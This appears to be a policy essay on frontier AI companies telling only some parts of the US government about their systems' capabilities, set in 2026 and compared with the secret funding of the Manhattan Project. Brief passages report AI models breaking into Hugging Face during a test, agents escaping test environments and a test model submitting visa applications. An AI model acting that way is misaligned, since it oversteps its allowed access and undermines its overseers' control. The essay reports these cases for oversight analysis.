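# Telling One Part of Government About Frontier AI Capabilities and Not the Rest

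## What does it mean to tell only part of the government?

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. It learns what those systems can do before anyone else, and it has considerable choice about whom to tell. Selective disclosure means telling some parts of the government about a capability while withholding that information from others.

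In a hypothetical case, a company finishes training a system in March that can do most of the company's AI research. The system proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, reads the results and decides what to try next, while the human researchers mostly check its work. The company uses the system internally but does not release it. In April, two executives brief six officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and the security of government communications. Nobody tells the president's staff, the congressional committees that oversee the agency, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre or the courts. Customers still use last year's model. The company has not lied, and a spokesman could truthfully tell a reporter that "the government" knows about the system.

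Companies are openly trying to bring about the technical half of the story. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as aiming for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

### Why the company knows first

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside the company, before or without public release. Staff can start using a model as soon as it is useful to them, which may be well before the company is ready to sell it. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and has claimed that the model raised its staff's productivity fourfold on average, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

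How long the gap lasts is uncertain. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, guesses that the public hears of a frontier capability roughly three to nine months after it exists, but offers no data for this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, raises the possibility that companies will never release their most advanced systems, because the systems are worth more in internal use than on the market.

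Once a product is on sale, customers complain about it, academics test it, journalists write about it and rivals take it apart. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces none of these signals, so officials learn what the company decides to tell them. By contrast, nuclear regulation places federal inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols before testing begins. For AI, Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need information to exercise oversight but can compel it only through oversight. Their example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2025. It would let regulators demand a company's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask.

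Employees do talk to reporters. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the news site Axios drew on more than two dozen sources for an account of unreleased systems more powerful than any available. But a leak gives the public only a rumour, without the chance to ask follow-up questions that officials get in a briefing.

Even an agency that is briefed may learn little. Charnock and colleagues list what an outsider would need in order to judge an internal system: its scores on tests of AI research ability, the share of the company's computing power it uses, how long it works without human steering, what fraction of its changes to the training process an expert reviews, and who may use it. In the invented case, the executives could tell the NSA only that they have "a strong new coding model." The agency would then know that the system exists but not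 the one fact that matters about it.

### Knowledge, access and control

A developer can tell officials that a capability exists, and can also give them access to use the system themselves or some control over what happens to it. People often call all three "sharing with the government", but it matters a great deal which of them a company has done.

People inside and outside government can know different amounts about the same AI capability. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not publish the discoveries, and a US official would not name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic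 Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The head of Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, confirmed that he had been briefed and could not yet give all the details, in a post quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. So the developers knew the mathematics, some officials knew at least what the developers had told them, and a few infrastructure firms knew something. Everyone else knew only what had been announced and could not check the agencies' assurance about the threat.

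Access lets officials test a company's claims for themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). How much officials can learn depends on which version they receive. Developers often use "helpful-only" models internally, which Kwon and Casper describe as built to comply with any request, and may connect them to company code and let them start training runs. An agency that receives the more restricted version meant for customers has access but may still badly underestimate what the company has.

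Access can also end. In June 2026, the NSA reportedly lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which it was using to search for software weaknesses, during a dispute between the company and the administration. New York Telegraph's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool* is a third-hand account, reprinted from the Russian state outlet RT, which was relaying the *New York Times*. If the account is right, the agency's officials still have whatever knowledge of the model they gained before losing access.

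Control is the power to decide what the system does, who else may use it, and whether the company trains it further or releases it. Developers normally keep this power, but officials can gain some of it without buying or seizing anything. The *New York Times* reported in December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report. If the companies had agreed, the NSA would have gained some control over their cryptography research and who does it.

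Control does not require knowledge, since Congress could ban a whole class of systems without learning that one already exists. In the invented case, the six officials have only knowledge. If the company then gave accounts to them and to nobody else outside its leadership, they would share in exclusive access, meaning that only a few people could use the AI system's strongest capabilities. Concern about exclusive access is why Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes separate recommendations for sharing information and sharing capabilities.

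### Separation of powers and classification

Two features of American government explain why it matters which officials are told. The first is the separation of powers. Congress makes the laws and approves spending, the president runs the executive branch, and the courts decide disputes and can hold the other two to the law. The fifty states also keep large powers of their own. The Constitution divides authority so that one part of government can check another, but a part that doesn't know what is going on can't check very much. Oversight is the power of a legislature, court or independent body to learn what officials are doing and then correct it.

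Classification is the executive branch's system for restricting information that its officials judge would damage national security if released. The three levels are confidential, secret and top secret. To see classified information, an official ordinarily needs both a clearance for its level and a "need to know" that specific information. For some matters, the executive sets up a special access programme, which restricts information more tightly than its level alone would require. Because the executive branch controls classification, its officials have a large say in what the people overseeing them can see.

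Classification applies to the government's information. Except for nuclear weapons data, a company's discovery does not become classified merely because it is dangerous. Ordinarily the government must own, produce, commission or control the information. After its April briefing, the invented company could therefore keep the details of its system as a trade secret or describe them to the press, unless a contract or order prevented it. The NSA officials could not share their own notes on the system with the press if the agency had classified them.

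### Who might hear, and what they could do

| Recipient | What it could do with the information | What it could not easily do |
|---|---|---|
| President and White House staff | Direct the executive agencies, bargain with the company, raise the matter with foreign leaders | Pass a law or vote money |
| Security agency, such as the NSA | Check the claim with its own experts, protect government networks, use the capability for intelligence work | Explain itself in public |
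| Civilian testing body | Test the system, compare it with rival systems, publish findings, propose standards | Force a company to hand over a model |
| Congressional leaders | Question senior officials, steer bills and budgets, press for a wider briefing | Consult colleagues, if the briefing was in confidence |
| Congressional committees | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, draft laws, threaten an agency's budget | Change the law without the rest of Congress |
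| All members of Congress | Debate and vote on legislation | Keep a secret for long |
| Courts | Order the parties to produce evidence, halt unlawful conduct | Act before somebody brings a case |
| State governments | Enforce state safety and consumer law, demand reports, sue | Obtain classified federal information |
| The public | Vote, protest, sue, stop buying, examine the company's claims independently | Verify much without access to the system |

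The invented company has picked a recipient that could do a great deal with the system and say very little about it.

The rows are less separate than they look. The civilian testing body in the United States is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (formerly the AI Safety Institute, then CAISI). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of the same Associated Press story, adds that Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on certain systems had stopped appearing in public. A company that tells CAISSI may therefore in effect be telling the White House, and cannot assume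 that Congress will hear.

Some recipients also lack the full powers of their institution. A committee can issue a subpoena, but two senators acting alone can do little more than write a letter. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds did so in October, pressing the administration for federal safety standards and independent testing.

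### The forms that selective disclosure takes

A company may tell one branch of government and leave out the others. The AI Futures Project expects this to happen with the most powerful systems, where only corporate leaders and a few people in the executive branch would read the reports. It compares this to the secrecy that the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, maintained towards Congress.

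A company may also tell one agency but not the president, as in the invented case. This secrecy looks hard to maintain, because the agency works for the president and any of the six officials might mention the briefing to a superior. While it lasts, even the president, who answers to voters for the agency's conduct, does not know what the agency knows.

A company could also show favouritism by telling only the leaders of the party it expects to be friendlier. That party could then use facts its opponents lacked to decide whether to prepare legislation. The law already allows the executive to brief only the Gang of Eight, instead of the full intelligence committees, on some covert actions. Those eight congressional leaders come from both parties, but no such rule governs whom a company's executives may call.

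The law already requires some disclosure to one level of government. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, requires developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries need not include the underlying test data and that the statute provides no independent way to verify them. If the statute covers the invented company, the company may still have to send California a summary, but it would concern risk, and state officials might have to infer the capability from it. Disclosure can also exclude foreign governments. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it was sure that American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

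Finally, a company may tell a personal patron, such as a senator, cabinet secretary or presidential adviser whom its executives trust and who has been useful to them. Because the company informs a person rather than an institution, no agency need have a record of the disclosure, and the government can lose the knowledge when the patron leaves office. If the patron tells allies, the informed group becomes a faction, meaning officials who share an interest and act together, whether or not they form a legal body such as an agency. Outsiders would find this form the hardest to detect.

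### Whose silence it is

To an uninformed legislator, missing information looks the same whoever withheld it. Often the company has chosen to say nothing because no rule requires it to disclose anything. According to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly walled off its cryptography research inside the company before the NSA made any request.

Officials may instead have asked for the silence, as the NSA and the White House reportedly did in the cases above. The law may also require it, through classification, the secrecy terms of a government contract or a court order, and an employee who talks may then risk prosecution. Officials also keep information secret themselves. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August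 2026 and did not publish it. Many details of the process were already confidential when Tucker (2026) described it that month in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. Executive Order 14409, under which the Director of the NSA designates certain models for their cyber capabilities, is part of the same new system.

A government request is hard to distinguish from an order when the government is both a company's customer and its regulator. The administration placed export restrictions on Anthropic, and later that month the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos 5. A company with that experience will probably not treat the next polite request as optional.

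Suppose that at the end of the April briefing, one of the six officials asks the executives not to tell anyone else about the system, and they agree. This doesn't change what the committees know. But a senator who later finds out would have a complaint against the agency as well as the company, and it would be less clear that the company is the one hiding the system, or that it is hidden from "the government."

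## Who in the US government learns about frontier AI models now?

In 2026 the officials who learned most about frontier models worked for the president. Congress got a few briefings and spent the summer and autumn asking for more. These exchanges show which officials developers talk to, on what terms, and how far the information spreads afterwards, though none is quite like the invented company's April briefing at the NSA.

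### Mythos and the first briefings of Congress

Washington's attention turned to frontier models with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from public release because it feared the model could do damage by exploiting security flaws. It is less clear when Anthropic first told the executive branch about Mythos than when it told Congress. One clue is an interview with Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, published in mid-June as *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026). McGuire said that Mythos had caused a "sea change" in Washington and that the Trump administration's hands-off policy had ended about four months earlier. He was speaking loosely, but if he was roughly right, the executive branch was already changing its policy some weeks before the congressional briefings.

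On a Thursday in late April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions, according to A News, citing Axios. The briefings were among the first the companies had given Congress about the cyber threats their new models posed. OpenAI was releasing its model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers to different groups of users. A committee aide said the sessions dealt mainly with the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, but also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

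By then the public knew that Mythos existed and that Anthropic thought it dangerous. The staff could not freely share whatever else the companies told them in private, even with colleagues on other committees.

In May, Anthropic gave members of the committee a live demonstration of Mythos finding software flaws, one of the first for Congress according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. In June, the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing with four outside witnesses. None came from Anthropic or OpenAI, although one represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that both companies belong to. The demonstration suggests that Anthropic was not trying to keep Congress ignorant. Still, this was only one committee of one chamber, and its members learned about a model whose existence Anthropic had already announced.

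### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that the signing followed weeks of infighting in the administration over how restrictive and how mandatory the order's testing programme should be. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework.

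The benchmark is a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. Officials must use it to set a threshold, and a model that reaches the threshold may become a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order names the officials who take part:

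| Official | Designing the benchmark and framework | Deciding which models are covered |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of War (the defence secretary), through the Director of the NSA | Jointly responsible | The NSA Director decides |
| Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Jointly responsible | The CISA Director advises |
| Secretary of the Treasury | Jointly responsible | No named part |
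| White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director | Advises | The National Cyber Director advises |
| President's assistant for science and technology | Advises | Advises |
| Secretary of Commerce, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Advises | No named part |

Everyone on the list belongs to the executive branch. The Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testing centre CAISI, advises on the design but has no named role in deciding which models count.

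The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask officials whether a model still under development meets the threshold. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and it can work with executive branch officials to choose those partners. The order says the access should come with suitable confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which would restrict what officials may repeat.

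The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports have often described it as a period before public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order, the government's access could begin as early as 2 August, about two months before the public's, or as late as 31 August, because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum.

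If the company never plans to release the model to anyone, the period never starts. The invented company could therefore comply fully with the framework without giving anyone access to its system. It could ask the government whether the model qualified, but it would not have to, and the order expressly bars reading section 3 to authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. In addition, because the benchmark measures cyber capability, a system that was exceptionally good at AI research but only moderately good at hacking might fall below the threshold.

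Section 3 neither provides for nor forbids a report to Congress. Other statutes might require officials to inform the committees, but nothing in the order entitles a member of Congress to know how many models the NSA has designated.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Within two weeks of signing the order, the administration took much more forceful action. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Schneider, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently telephoned someone in the administration that Thursday about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a private "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular item.

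McGuire explained that the letter made it illegal for any foreigner to use the model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not readily tell which of its users were American, so it took the model offline for everyone. Some Anthropic staff presumably lost access to a model they had worked on.

Unlike in the invented case, the model itself was not secret, and anyone could have tried Fable 5 for three days. But people outside the administration and the companies did not have the evidence of the flaw or the text of the legal order. Even McGuire, a specialist in such controls, said he could not tell exactly how the order applied to people who used the model over the internet without seeing the letter. The affair also suggests that a developer does not fully control what officials learn. If the account of the telephone call is right, the administration heard about the problem from Amazon,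 an investor in Anthropic.

Later the same month, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners that the government had approved. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The White House had already previewed the model's abilities. A source told Axios that the administration stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

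Altman also discussed the model with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. His concern implies that one part of the executive branch cannot assume the others know what it knows. Altman told employees in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The public learned of the request because news outlets obtained the memo and found a source. Axios mentioned no role for Congress.

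GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, so the delay lasted just weeks. Until then, the only people who could judge whether the delay was justified were the officials who had asked for it, the company that had agreed to it and the partners they had chosen.

### The framework that companies have read

The order's 60-day period ended at the start of August. On 4 August, representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials in Washington to review the draft framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. McGuire called the decision "baffling". In June he had been less concerned about classified evaluation standards. He thought publishing them would probably help, but that the administration could manage without doing so because so few companies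 were involved.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed sources. It reportedly covers closed-source models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either condition (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Officials from several agencies carry out the review. Companies were to submit models as close to launch as possible, rather than early versions.

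That last detail matters for internal deployment because officials would learn about the launch version in some detail but perhaps very little about the less restricted version the company's researchers use. However, Nolan noticed one reported provision that might restrict internal use. During the review, submitted models would sit in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", which seems to mean the company's staff would have to stop or reduce their use of the model. If so, the framework would affect internal use for up to 30 days, near the end.

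The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose trained weights anybody can download. Their developers were also largely absent from the preview, as Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Small developers cannot easily prepare for rules that only their larger rivals have read. Some open-weight developers also worry that customers will come to prefer closed models with a reputation for government approval.

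Forlini could not determine whether the administration kept the framework confidential for national security, to avoid comment from outside researchers, or for another reason. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and there is an obvious case for that because a published threshold for cyber capability would help developers stay just under it and might show attackers what to look for. But the order does not classify the framework, which sets out who submits what, when, and to whom.

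A commentary at Semafor defended the secrecy of the framework's testing better than the White House did. Its writer conceded that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, but argued that no one can yet certify an AI model as safe. He said the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could be valuable for cyber attack and defence and which it would want to keep private anyway. This justifies keeping the test results secret, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping the procedure secret. It also implies that the framework serves the security agencies more than it reassures the public.

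People with different political views criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute believed that a licensing regime was forming in secret. In early September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter urging the White House to release the document, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

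Voluntary, confidential testing does not show that anyone concealed a capability. A company that submits a nearly finished model is showing officials something it plans to release soon, and it may announce that it has done so. In early September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive". But CBS News pointed out that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one took place. If they say nothing, a legislator cannot tell whether officials tested a model thoroughly or never received it.

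### What members of Congress have asked for

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to senior officials on 3 August, the day before the companies met. They asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to advanced models within 30 days, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their complaint about a "black-box U.S. Government process". Much of their argument was commercial. They wrote that customers may turn to Chinese models if American ones can disappear without explanation.

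If the administration replied, it did not settle the matter. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 6 October Elizabeth Warren and another Democratic senator were asking how much industry had influenced the framework, which was still unreleased.

On 14 September, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier AI, Chinese access to advanced chips and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Schumer and Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, are both among the Gang of Eight congressional leaders. Either may have had private briefings, so their requests don't show that they knew nothing. But because they could not freely share secrets with their colleagues,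 they had good reason to want those colleagues told officially.

Republicans suggested other ways to share information. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race with China, but he wanted members of Congress to meet the companies' top executives, which would give them information that had not passed through the administration. Senator Todd Young of Indiana wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 24 September to ask for formal discussions between the National Security Council and AI developers (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). The president's security advisers would learn more from these discussions, but Congress would benefit only if the advisers passed on what they learned.

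In a letter to House leaders on 15 September, ten members from both parties objected to relying on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. During a test that summer, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, and the members noted that OpenAI did not know about it for roughly a week. A duty to disclose would not have helped during that week, because a company cannot tell any part of the government what its system has done until it finds out itself.

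The House then recessed a day earlier than planned, until after the elections. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had already opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, so questions were also coming from within the president's own party.

### The testing centre stops publishing

CAISI was the most promising way a technical finding about a model could reach everyone, until it stopped publishing the safety reports that Congress asked about in August.

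The centre's leadership had been unstable for months. In April it hired a director who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. Meanwhile, OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

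The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report that Reuters summarised and CNA carried on 12 October. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where decisions are made. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press for a November article that CAISSI staff reported informally to the White House.

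Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that working near the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since an office with a much larger budget and the president's attention might run excellent tests whose results nobody outside the White House reads.

Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If the reported move goes ahead, the people who test models will answer to the people who decide whether to ask for a delay. That might make decisions faster and better informed, but it would also make it harder for anyone to discover that a decision had gone against the test results. Around April, Lutnick reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. This was some months before anyone in Congress asked about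 the missing reports, and nobody has shown that the invitation led to those questions.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but he did not list Congress.

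At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That week its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

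Michael is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and others disclosed further cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. At the task force's 12 November meeting, Michael reported progress on national standards for reporting incidents.

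Incident reports would also tell officials about capabilities, because a report that a model broke into a company shows that the model is capable of doing so. The new system may become the quickest way for the government to learn what unreleased models can do. But a Pentagon official is building it for a task force under the intelligence director, and it is not yet clear whether anyone else will see the reports. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Ferguson's seat complicates this criticism a little, because his commission protects consumers.

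The task force was still dealing directly with the companies on 3 December, when its members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the signatories of a voluntary accord on self-policing that Trump had announced in September. The companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These steps, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, would create new groups of people who know a good deal about each company's models. According to the White House's statement, those groups would be inside the companies or paid by them. The statement included no plan for a report to Congress.

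In the same statement, the government repeated its assurance about the companies' recent cryptography discoveries, and this time the companies gave it too. That makes the assurance somewhat more credible, since the companies know the mathematics best, but the public still had no way to check it.

### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Until the new Congress meets in January, the Democrats who wrote the year's letters remain in the minority and can mostly only ask for information. After that they will chair the committees, and a chair can usually start an investigation and issue a subpoena.

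Democrats and outside groups have indicated that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents will be on the oversight agenda, where it will compete for attention with data centres, surveillance and the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. New legislation is less certain than new hearings. In its survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for rules on frontier models but notes that a divided government makes their scope and timing hard to predict. One bill, introduced in November, would make review by the NSA mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

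In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and inform Congress. This could work quickly, but a caucus has no subpoena power, so it depends on what those contacts choose to tell its members.

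Congress has also not decided which of its committees should be told. Several share responsibility for AI, so a company or agency can brief one and truthfully say it has briefed Congress. A single panel would make that harder. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled one out as of October, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI and challenged Schumer for the Democratic leadership. Schumer won on 1 December and has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

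## How was the atomic bomb kept from Congress and Parliament?

In 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than War Department officials could find without asking Congress, so they told seven legislators what the money was for and asked them to keep the others from finding out. A few years later, in peacetime, Britain's leaders hid their own atomic bomb from Parliament.

### Paying for the bomb

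The first funding was small. By February 1940 the Army and Navy had transferred $6,000 for materials, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the government published in August 1945. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018) reports that in October 1941 President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime science, to work out what a bomb would cost, and indicated that he would find the money. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, records that the physicist Ernest Lawrence received $400,000 that December to continue separating uranium with magnets.

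The atomic bomb project was at first expected to cost too little to require going to Congress. When General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, the Army still expected the whole project to cost less than $100 million. Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a* (2025) quotes this from Groves's memoir, where he adds that his construction branch spent more than that in a normal week. The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

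Until 1944, officials paid for the bomb project mostly with money that Congress had voted for other things, including part of the funds appropriated to the Army Corps of Engineers. Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the *New York Times*, described the practice in the Statecraft interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, but said she did not know exactly how the officials managed it. The Corps was a sensible place to hide the spending because it was running the project and its ordinary work was large-scale construction.

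By 1944 this no longer produced enough money, and officials feared that Germany was moving faster, so they asked Congress for money specifically for the bomb. Congress approved $800 million in the annual military spending bill, under the heading "expediting production". The report on the bill's hearings explained the heading in a paragraph about giving the armed forces modern equipment. The phrase was literally true, since the bomb was equipment and the money did speed up its production, but a legislator reading it would have thought of shells and aircraft. Edmondson, who reads spending bills for a living and looks for odd items in them, said this one would not have caught her eye.

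In February 1945 the War Department ran short of money under the "expediting production" heading and asked a House subcommittee for permission to move funds there from other appropriations. In a closed session it told the members that the extra money was for an extremely secret project on which it had already spent $1.2 billion. The journalist Tim Weiner, who wrote a book about secret military spending, regards the 1944 item as the first American "black budget", meaning money that Congress votes without most of its members knowing the purpose. The method spread to many other programmes during the Cold War.

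### The seven

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, went to the House leaders in February 1944. He brought Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, who was highly respected in Congress. In June Stimson met a group of senators. Marshall couldn't attend because of another obligation, and Stimson wrote in his diary that he was disappointed.

Popular accounts disagree about whether seven or eight legislators knew. Statecraft's introduction says eight, while Edmondson says "seven or eight" at one point and seven at another. The interview does not name an eighth. A memorandum that the general running the project sent to Stimson on 23 April 1945, Groves (1945), in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, gives a list, and it has seven names:

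| House of Representatives | Senate |
|---|---|
| Sam Rayburn, Speaker (Democrat) | Alben Barkley, majority leader (Democrat) |
| John McCormack, majority leader (Democrat) | Wallace White, minority leader (Republican) |
| Joseph Martin, minority leader (Republican) | Elmer Thomas of Oklahoma (Democrat) |
| | Styles Bridges (Republican) |

Seven is the better figure, because Groves gave the names to the man who had led the briefings and would have noticed a mistake, although Groves was not always a reliable witness, as Edmondson warns. A War Department memorandum from two months earlier also fits the list. It proposes talking to the leaders "with whom you have already discussed the matter" and to the chairmen of the appropriations committees, which implies that the chairmen had not yet been told.

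Congress then had 531 seats, so a little over one per cent of its members knew what the money would buy. Roosevelt had approved the list of those members, which included the leaders of both parties in both chambers, much as the Gang of Eight does now.

Groves wrote that the president allowed the briefings "in order to maintain security" while Congress considered the appropriations. The War Department told the seven leaders because Stimson and his colleagues wanted them to hide the money in the bill and damp down any questions or debate about it. The leaders agreed. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found one senator who objected to an unrelated provision, and nobody who asked about "expediting production". She could not tell whether the leaders had silenced anyone or the item had escaped notice.

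The seven probably could not have judged what they heard. Rayburn said later that before the meeting he had never heard of Bush, whom one person in the military establishment reportedly ranked second only to Roosevelt in importance to the war effort. Thomas wrote in his memoirs that he did not know the word "fission". One senator got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. A legislator in that position has no expert to consult and no colleague to compare notes with, so he can only trust the visitors or refuse them the money in the middle of a war. The visitors knew this, and according to Edmondson they spoke respectfully to Congress as an equal branch of government while privately regarding the meetings as a chore they had to do to get money.

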